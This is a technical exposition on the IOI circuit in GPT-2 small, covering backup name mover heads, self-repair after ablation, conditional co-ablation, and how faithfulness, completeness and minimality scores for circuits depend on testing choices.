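Using path patching, Wang and colleagues had found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy "Mary" to the output. To check whether they had missed any others, they knocked out all three at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, from 3.56 to roughly 3.4. "Mary" was still about 30 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the intact model.

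Wang and colleagues then repeated the first step of the backward search, path patching to the logits, on the damaged model. Heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. Some of these were S-inhibition heads, which they had already classified. Eight others had an effect above 2%, and they called these "backup name movers". The negative name movers now lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 even raised it.

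### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight heads resemble name movers in the undamaged model. The last column of the table follows from the order of the layers.

| Heads | Behaviour at END before the knockout | Name movers whose removal can change the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | None |
| 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble name movers | 9.6, 9.9 |
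| 10.2 | Attends equally to IO and S1 and copies both | 9.6, 9.9 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to IO and S1 and copies both | All three |
| 11.2 | Attends more to S1 and copies it | All three |
| 9.7 | Attends to S2 and lowers that name's score | None |

The paper's main text describes head 9.7 as copying S2, while its appendix reports that the head writes negatively. The appendix fits better with the head's helpful effect, since copying S2 ("John") would lower the logit difference.

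Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot start doing something new when the name movers are missing, although the name "backup" suggests that each backup head does. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing a head from layer 9 or 10 does not change what another layer 9 head writes. The later MLPs and the final normalisation may turn the same output into a larger effect on the logits, or the two heads may already have been close to the 2% threshold.

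Wang and colleagues note that the exact choice of backups does not significantly change the circuit's behaviour. The backups are also individually the least important heads for the task. Moving the threshold slightly would therefore change the number of heads in the circuit, but probably not how well the circuit performs.

### Direct effect and effect after knockout

A head's direct effect and the effect of knocking it out can differ greatly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between them to measure self-repair, which is the compensation that later parts of a model provide when a component is missing:

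$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the knockout, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The gap is very large for the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each group of heads in GPT-2 small wrote in the direction of "Mary" minus "John", before and after removing the three name movers. They used a single sentence template and replaced the removed outputs with zeros, so their logit differences don't match those in the original study.

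| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The three name movers directly supplied almost the whole logit difference, yet removing them reduced it by only 0.28. The backups accounted for slightly less than half of the compensation from heads. The rest came from the other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

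Compensation is a problem for any method that removes one component at a time and ranks components by the damage. A name mover looks unimportant because other heads make up for its loss, and a backup looks unimportant because the name movers are still working. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

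In the extreme case, no measurement of a single component in the intact model can identify a backup. Gong and colleagues show this with a simple model, in which $q$ is the primary component, $b$ is the backup and $y$ is the output:

$$y = q + (1 - q)\,b$$

Both components equal 1 when working and 0 when removed. With $q = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $b$ is, so removing $b$ has no effect. The gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is also $1 - q = 0$, so $b$ looks exactly like a component with no connection to the output. With $q = 0$, the output equals $b$, so removing $b$ changes it from 1 to 0.

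Self-repair is usually incomplete in practice, which makes the problem less severe. Rushing and Nanda argue that a search for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance will often leave them near the top of the ranking. Borderline components are more likely to be misjudged, especially when the model compensates for some much more than for others. Path patching to the logits also avoids much of the problem, which is how the original study could find the name movers.

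### Where the compensation comes from

McDougall and colleagues trace part of the compensation to copy suppression, their name for the way head 10.7 lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict. Removing the heads that predict "Mary" leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so they lower the score of "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism, so most of it must have other causes. Their account of copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's impact in GPT-2 small.

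Less suppression alone would bring head 10.7's negative effect towards zero but would not make it positive. A possible explanation is that the head suppresses "John" instead when the name movers are knocked out, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with values from 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed. In their examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the "Hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lowered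 the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less after the replacement.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the removed attention layer was in the middle of the network. The attention layers contributed more to this recovery after early removals, and the MLPs contributed more after later ones. When the attention layer removed was at layer 23 of 32, the MLPs provided almost all of the compensation, and the removed layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in it.

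Removing a whole layer is a much bigger change than removing one head, so Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on ordinary text. They used several models, including GPT-2 small, and ran most of them on about a million tokens from a standard training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and concentrated on the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. The rest of the model compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

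Some of this compensation comes from the final layer normalisation. If a head in the last layer is the only thing that changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the removal. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so $S'$ tends to be smaller than $S$, which amplifies the remaining contributions. The same formula applies to a difference between two logits. With a ratio of 1.02, the first term would add about 0.07 to the IOI logit difference of 3.56.

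Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in Pythia-160M, where the final normalisation is the only step that can react to a change in a last-layer head. For one such head, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because it depends on limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%.

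Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head. Suppose a head adds $x$ to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate varies with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating ones on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

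None of these mechanisms explains why a head such as 10.6 would write "Mary" more strongly. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers can do the same job, each improving on the prediction so far. An early layer signals that a name needs copying, and the name movers copy it and cancel the signal, so later heads have no signal to respond to. If the name movers are missing, the signal remains and the later heads respond to it.

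Rushing and Nanda support this by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which makes the backups start copying names. The backups also copy names in ordinary text without any knockout, so they do more than compensate for missing heads. The explanation cannot apply to heads 9.0 and 9.7, which do not receive the name movers' output. Rushing and Nanda also note informal evidence that other heads do not compensate in this way for induction and previous token heads, so they regard the hypothesis as speculative.

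### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it could benefit from several heads that can do the same job.

McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout explanation disproved, because their model shows self-repair and was trained without any form of dropout. Their result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, but GPT-2 small might still have had fewer or weaker backups if OpenAI had trained it without dropout. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

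As an alternative, McGrath and colleagues propose that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness in the same way. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. Some self-repair may arise without such a reward. The part that comes from normalisation is a side effect of the arithmetic, and copy suppression is useful even when no component breaks, because it improves the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

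### Ranking heads by how much their importance grows

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, searches for backups by removing each head twice. The researcher first removes it from the intact model, then from a model that is already missing a chosen set of primary heads. The score is the increase in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid \text{primary heads removed}) - E(u \mid \text{intact})$$

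$E$ measures how much removing head $u$ changes the model's predictions. If $v_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, and $p_i$ is that token's probability in the intact model, then

$$E = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

Subtracting $\bar v$ means that raising every logit equally counts as no change. The formula covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher does not have to specify the correct answer.

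Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary heads and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They scored each ranking by its AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head from the original study ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ordering would give 0.5.

| Replacement for removed outputs | Removing one head at a time | Conditional co-ablation |
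|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Value from another prompt or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The advantage therefore does not depend on the replacement. Comparing the two models is essential, since ranking heads only by their effect in the damaged model gave 0.758 with zeros. The choice of which heads to remove first also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage at a similar depth, and the 16 closest matches gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

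They also checked whether normalisation was producing the result by holding its scaling factors at their original values. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so normalisation contributes to that growth but does not explain most of it.

The method can have a high AUC without returning the original list. With zeros, its top eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included six. The test also relies on labels that came from a similar knockout. Ranking heads by how much their direct effect grew, which is close to how Wang and colleagues chose the backups, gave an AUC of 0.971.

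To address this, Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing the name movers. They looked for heads that attend to IO and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. They found three of the original backups and two other heads, 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for removing one head at a time. This is stronger evidence that the method finds heads with a hidden ability to copy names, and it suggests that the original list of eight was incomplete.

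### Whether a backup belongs in the circuit

Without the backups, the circuit would respond differently from the model when a researcher removes the name movers. Wang and colleagues included them because their completeness criterion tests for this gap. Gong and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how much the logit difference fell in the full model and in each circuit after the same removal. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the published circuit. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation to the circuit without backups reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

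A small gap does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Eight heads chosen only by their effect in the damaged model gave an even smaller gap of 0.18, although only one of them was an original backup. Removing those eight along with the name movers changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the original backups did.

Gong and colleagues also tested how much the compensation depends on the backups' reaction. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.7, which is still two thirds of the intact model's value. Adding the backups to the circuit therefore accounts for only part of the compensation. Some also comes from negative heads, MLPs and normalisation.

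Whether to include the backups depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. They add little to an account of how GPT-2 small normally chooses "Mary", although they make a direct contribution of 0.57. They are necessary for predicting what happens when someone removes the name movers, for example to try to delete the behaviour from the model. A researcher can serve both purposes by listing the backups separately, with the knockout that revealed them and the threshold for including them.

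## Testing whether the circuit is faithful

Researchers can study a circuit in place of the full model only if the circuit does the task about as well on its own. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if every edge outside it can be ablated without changing the model's performance. A circuit can resemble an earlier one without meeting this standard equally well. The paper compares EAP and EAP-IG, two fast search methods that use gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. Both found circuits whose nodes overlapped heavily with those from earlier causal experiments, but the EAP circuits were less faithful than the EAP-IG circuits.

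Wang and colleagues measure a circuit's performance by its average logit difference:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \text{IOI}}\left[f(C(X);\,X)\right]$$

Here $C(X)$ is the circuit's output on an IOI prompt $X$, and $f$ is the logit difference. The faithfulness score is the gap between the circuit and the full model $M$:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model has an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's is 3.10, which is 0.46 lower, so it recovers 87% of the model's performance. On a prompt with the circuit's average difference, "Mary" is about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times at the full model's average.

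### A smaller circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, a gap of about 3%.

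The smaller circuit probably scores well because its omissions offset each other. Backup heads slightly raise the logit difference even in the intact model, and negative heads lower it, so leaving out both kinds changes it less than leaving out only one. But the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, are among the five heads with the largest direct effects on the output, so a circuit without them nearly matches the model's logit difference but misrepresents how the model produces it. The smaller circuit also matches the model less well once heads are removed from both, which is what the completeness test measures.

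*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, by Niels and Iván, illustrates the problem with a toy example. A task needs component A and a second step that either B1 or B2 can perform. Normally B1 performs it and inhibits B2, but if B1 is missing, B2 performs it instead. The circuits {A, B1}, {A, B2} and {A, B1, B2} all match the full model perfectly. Yet B2 does nothing in the intact model, and it works in {A, B2} only because the test removed B1.

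A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit can do the task after the rest of the model has been knocked out, but not that the model normally does it that way. The circuit's size also matters, because a circuit that included the whole model would score perfectly.

### How the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues remeasured the published circuit's faithfulness, changing one part of the procedure at a time. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the model's does, and a negative score means that it favors the wrong name.

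| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | Much higher, with an average close to 150% |
| Ignore token positions | Consistently lower |
| Use more ABC prompts in each average | Rises steadily |
| Use only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts | Consistently higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

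The original test keeps each head's output only at its positions in the circuit, so head 9.9 keeps its output at END and has it replaced everywhere else. The version that ignores positions keeps the outputs of the circuit's heads throughout the prompt. For a prompt of sixteen tokens, it preserves the outputs of 416 head-position pairs instead of about 26. Its lower score is surprising because it replaces less of the model, and suggests that the outputs of some of the circuit's heads at positions outside the circuit reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

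Miller and colleagues found the opposite for a published circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Its original test ignored positions, and the score dropped sharply when they took positions into account. They concluded that the circuit's components contributed significantly at positions its description left out. No general rule converts a score from one kind of test into a score from the other.

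Miller and colleagues report in their blog post on the work that averaging over only about four ABC prompts is enough to reproduce the 87%. They also found that the public version of the IOI code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates, which may explain why the original averages used so few.

The difference between the circuit's scores on BABA and ABBA prompts is more informative about the circuit itself. The written solution to the task treats the two word orders alike. If the circuit recovers more of the model's behaviour on one of them, it is missing something that depends on word order. The overall 87% would then combine a better score with a worse one.

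### A circuit of edges tested as a set of heads

The largest change in the table comes from a mismatch between the circuit Wang and colleagues describe and the way they test it. They describe heads joined by particular connections. For example, previous token heads feed the induction heads' keys, and S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries. But their faithfulness test removes heads, not individual connections, so information can still pass between any two remaining heads, even if the circuit includes no connection between them.

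Miller and colleagues give the example of the connections from the previous token heads to the name movers, which the test leaves intact although they are not part of the circuit. The 26 heads form 295 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, and the test leaves the connections in all of them intact. The links that the study describes between classes of heads cover at most 88 of these pairs, counting every S-inhibition head as feeding every name mover, negative head and backup. The 87% is therefore the score of a circuit with many more connections than the one in the explanation.

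To test the described circuit, researchers replace what each head receives along every connection except those the circuit lists. Miller and colleagues did this at the positions the circuit specifies, which they consider the closest match to the original hypothesis. A score of 150% would correspond to a logit difference of about 5.3, making "Mary" about 200 times as probable as "John".

The excess over 100% is also an error. It means that the unlisted connections normally reduce the logit difference. One of these may be the connection from the layer 9 name movers to the negative heads, which drives copy suppression. If the edge test cuts that connection, the negative heads should suppress "Mary" less.

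This weakens the claim that the listed connections are enough to explain the behaviour, but it does not undermine the evidence that the 26 heads matter, which came mainly from path patching and knockouts. Miller and colleagues argue that with another test, the researchers might have included different edges and arrived at a different account of the algorithm.

### Dividing averages and averaging ratios

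Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's logit differences, averaged the model's, and divided one by the other. The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages. Suppose there are two prompts:

| | Model | Circuit | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.0 | 142% |

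Dividing the averages gives 3.0/3.25, or 92%, but averaging the percentages gives 142%. The first method is also an average of the percentages, but it weights each by the model's own logit difference:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M(x)\cdot \frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]}$$

In this formula, $F(x)$ and $M(x)$ are the circuit's and the model's logit differences on a single prompt. Prompt 1 gets twelve times the weight of prompt 2 because the model's logit difference is twelve times as large on prompt 1.

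Miller and colleagues call the average of the percentages the more natural measure. They note that a reviewer of the IOI paper raised the difference between the two calculations, and they argue that the reply was mistaken. But the average of the percentages can be distorted by examples where the model gives the two names nearly equal logits. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error becomes a very large percentage. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit has recovered 10,000% of the model's logit difference.

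Prompts like this do occur. Miller and colleagues report a few extreme cases in the tens of thousands of per cent. Variengien, one of the IOI study's authors, found that the model's own logit difference had a standard deviation of about 1.1, around 30% of its mean. If the values followed a normal distribution, the model would prefer the wrong name on about 0.04% of prompts. It does so on 0.7%, so weak and reversed preferences are more common than a normal distribution would predict. He suspects that different names activate different structures in the model.

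Near-zero denominators explain the most extreme percentages, but probably not the rest of the variation. The interquartile range, which excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, still reached 50 percentage points in Miller and colleagues' tests, or about 1.8 logits for a prompt with the average logit difference. Although the circuit matches the model reasonably well on average, it matches much less well on a typical sentence, and few individual prompts scored close to 100%.

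### Errors that cancel

The faithfulness score compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise this objection against the IOI study specifically. Suppose that a circuit gives these logit differences:

| | Model | Circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The circuit's score differs from the model's by 3.5 on both prompts, and on the second the circuit scores the wrong name higher than the right one. These errors cancel when the scores are averaged, so the gap between the averages is zero and the circuit looks perfectly faithful.

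The simplest remedy is to measure the size of the error on each prompt before averaging. This can never give a smaller result than the original method:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|M(x) - F(x)|\,\right] \;\geq\; \left|\,\mathbb{E}[M(x)] - \mathbb{E}[F(x)]\,\right|$$

The average error per prompt is therefore at least 0.46, the published gap, and the spread between prompts suggests that it is considerably larger. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues base their own measure, the average unexplained effect, on per-prompt errors of this kind.

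They also recommend the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities with the circuit's over the whole vocabulary:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit, respectively, give to token $i$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on different prompts cannot cancel. It also depends on how much an error changes the prediction. If the two names in the last example were the only possible answers, the same error of 3.5 logits would give a divergence of about 0.05 on prompt 1 and about 0.76 on prompt 2, where it reverses the answer.

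KL divergence is also a harder test for the IOI circuit because it compares predictions for every word, not just the two names. GPT-2 small gives about half of its probability to other words, and Wang and colleagues did not try to explain those predictions. A circuit could therefore choose between the names exactly as the model does and still have a high divergence. To avoid this, a researcher can rescale the probabilities of the two names so that they add up to 1, as in the example.

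Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest reporting the largest error instead of the average when rare failures matter. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) applied this idea to three published circuits, looking for the inputs on which each one diverged most from the full model. They measured the difference with KL divergence and replaced the removed components with values from other prompts. The circuits for IOI and Python documentation failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Part of the divergence could come from the inserted values. The worst case found also depends on how many prompts the researcher tries, because a small sample can miss a rare failure.

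### Subtracting the fully ablated model

A percentage of the model's score is easy to interpret only if a model with no working circuit would score zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a later version of the measure that subtracts this baseline:

$$\text{normalised faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

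$F(\varnothing)$ is the score after ablating every node. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored close to 1 on a test of subject-verb agreement.

For the IOI circuit, the effect of normalising depends on the baseline:

| Fully ablated model | Calculation | Normalised score |
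|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | (3.10 − 1.0) / (3.56 − 1.0) | 82% |
| 0 | 3.10 / 3.56 | 87% |
| −1.0 | (3.10 + 1.0) / (3.56 + 1.0) | 90% |

The real baseline seems to be close to zero. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced all 144 heads, they measured a fall of 3.68 in the logit difference, which would take it from 3.56 to about −0.12. The normalised score would then be 3.22/3.68, or 87.5%, almost the same as the original score.

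Normalising matters more for measures such as accuracy, where guessing earns a positive score. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a question with three possible answers, and its circuit is right 60% of the time. The simple ratio is 67%. If the fully ablated model guesses, it is right 33% of the time, and the normalised score is 47%. But if the ablation inserts values from prompts with other answers, the fully ablated model may never be right, in which case the normalised score is 67% again. The normalised score therefore still depends on the replacement values. Normalising also doesn't prevent cancellation, because it still compares averages.

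### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test may still not describe how a model does a particular task. Its components might be useful on only some of the task's prompts, or the model might need them for almost everything. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They scored every component on each of 1,000 examples per task, using two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and took the top 10% as the circuit for that example. The circuit for the whole task consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits.

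Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

| | Heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
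| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific. The reverse was true of neuron circuits. IOI was an exception to the neuron result, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. Removing the components that appeared in the IOI circuit but not in another task's circuit also had little effect.

Changing the search method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap ranges from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

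The 26 heads in GPT-2 small may still be specific to IOI despite these results. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left out of their circuit. The IOI study also selected heads by their response to ABC prompts, which should exclude many general-purpose heads. But a faithfulness test on IOI prompts cannot settle the question, because a head required for every task would raise the score just as much as one used only to choose between names.

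### What to report

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure precisely and match it to their claim. A circuit made of edges needs an edge test, and a circuit with specified positions needs a test that respects them. For the IOI circuit, a full report would include the following:

| What to state | For the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| What the test removes | Heads, although the circuit is described by its edges |
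| Token positions | Each of the circuit's heads keeps its output only where the circuit specifies |
| Replacement values | Averages over about seven ABC prompts per template |
| Measure | Logit difference between the two names |
| Order of calculation | Average over prompts, then divide |
| Scores of circuit and model | 3.10 and 3.56 |
| Score of the fully ablated model | About −0.1, using individual ABC prompts |
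| Variation between prompts | Interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points |
| Size, and the best smaller circuit | 26 heads; a circuit of 13 heads comes within 0.1 of the model |

When several methods are reasonable, a researcher should choose one before seeing the scores and report the scores from the others too. Otherwise it is easy to settle on the method that makes the circuit look best. Variengien's best guess is that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many more paths also matter and are hard to describe briefly.

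## Testing whether the circuit is complete and minimal

A circuit can match the model's average score while leaving out components the model uses, or including components that make no difference. Wang and colleagues proposed a separate test for each problem. In both, they knock out more heads and measure the average logit difference, $F$, again.

### The completeness test

A complete circuit still matches the model when a researcher removes the same heads from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$, the incompleteness score

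$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. $M \setminus K$ is the full model with only the heads in $K$ knocked out. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with those heads knocked out too, along with everything outside the circuit. If $K$ is empty, the score is just the faithfulness gap.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and does the task if either chain works. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the scores are:

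| Circuit tested | Removed from both | Circuit | Model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ | $C_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | Both chains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$C_1$ on its own is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete because the model can still use $C_2$ when $C_1$ is missing. The backup heads in GPT-2 small create a similar situation.

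The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test. Wang and colleagues instead tested ten random subsets, each whole class of heads, and subsets with a large score that they found by greedy search.

"Interpretability in the Wild" describes every score from the random sets and whole classes as small. But the greedy search found a set with a score of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. A gap of 3.09 changes the odds of "Mary" over "John" by a factor of about 22, so the circuit and the model behave very differently without those heads.

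Ten random sets are a weak test. If one set in ten had a large score, ten draws would miss all of them 35% of the time. A random set also contains half of the circuit's heads on average. Removing that many may often disable both the circuit and the model, and their scores then match because both have failed.

The greedy search starts with nothing removed. At each step it picks ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random, tests the effect of removing each one, and removes the head with the largest effect. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness scores. According to their text, each step removes the head that gives the largest incompleteness score, but the printed algorithm removes the head that most changes the circuit's own performance. Either way, the search covered a tiny share of the possible sets, so the worst score could be higher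 than 3.09.

They list four of the sets it found:

| Heads removed | Classes |
|---|---|
| 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9 | Previous token, induction, name mover |
| 4.11, 5.8, 8.6, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | Previous token, induction, S-inhibition, name mover, negative |
| 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 10.7 | Previous token, induction, negative |
| 2.2, 3.0, 5.8, 9.9, 10.7, 11.2, 11.10 | Previous token, duplicate token, induction, name mover, backup, negative |

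Each set contains heads from several classes, which makes it hard to tell what the circuit is missing. All four sets include a previous token head and an induction head, so the circuit may leave out other ways the model detects or uses the repetition, but four sets are too few to establish this.

The greedy search also found similarly large gaps in the full circuit and the simpler 13-head circuit, which has no backup or negative heads. This comparison is approximate, because the search chose from only five candidates at each step for the smaller circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes from both the model and the 13-head circuit left the model performing much better, so those tests exposed the smaller circuit's gaps.

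Since the definition covers every possible $K$, one large score is enough to show that the published circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails the hardest tests. Their results support the narrower claim that the 13 extra heads make the circuit respond more like the model to the random and whole-class removals, but do not justify using the circuit to predict the effect of removing an arbitrary combination of heads.

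### The minimality test

A minimal circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Removing one head at a time would be the obvious test, but in the two-chain model every component would fail it, because the other chain still does the task. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove other heads first. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads for which the minimality score

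$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the two-chain model, a researcher can remove $C_2$ first. Removing any part of $C_1$ then changes the result from 1 to 0.

An appendix lists the sets and the logit differences for all 26 heads. The table below shows some of them, with each score as a percentage of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

| Head | Class | Removed first ($K$) | $F$ without $K$ | $F$ without $K$ and the head | Score |
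|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 5.5 | Induction | 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 10.7 | Negative | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 26% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5.8 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
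| 9.0 | Backup | All other name movers and backups, 10.7, 11.10 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

For head 8.10, for example, the score is (1.01 − 0.24)/3.56, or about 22%. For head 9.0, it is (0.45 − 0.41)/3.56, or about 1%.

These percentages do not rank the heads by importance, because $K$ differs from row to row. Removing head 10.7 from the intact circuit changes the logit difference by 0.65, a score of 18%, but removing it after head 11.10 gives 26%. For most heads, Wang and colleagues first removed the rest of the head's class. When that gave a low score, they chose another set to remove first. For head 5.8, they chose the two negative heads, which have a different function from 5.8.

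They removed six of the backup heads one after another and credited each head with the change in logit difference when it was removed. The logit difference fell from 2.11 to 0.81 over the six steps. Head 10.10, removed first, scored 6%, and head 11.2, removed fifth, scored 12%. Removing the heads in a different order could have divided the same total fall differently among them.

Head 9.6 passes the minimality test even though removing it improves performance. With the other two name movers already removed, removing 9.6 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, perhaps because the remaining heads overcompensate. The minimality score uses the absolute value of the change, so a head can pass by hindering the circuit. That makes sense for the negative heads, which the circuit includes because they hinder, but 9.6's score is not evidence that it helps.

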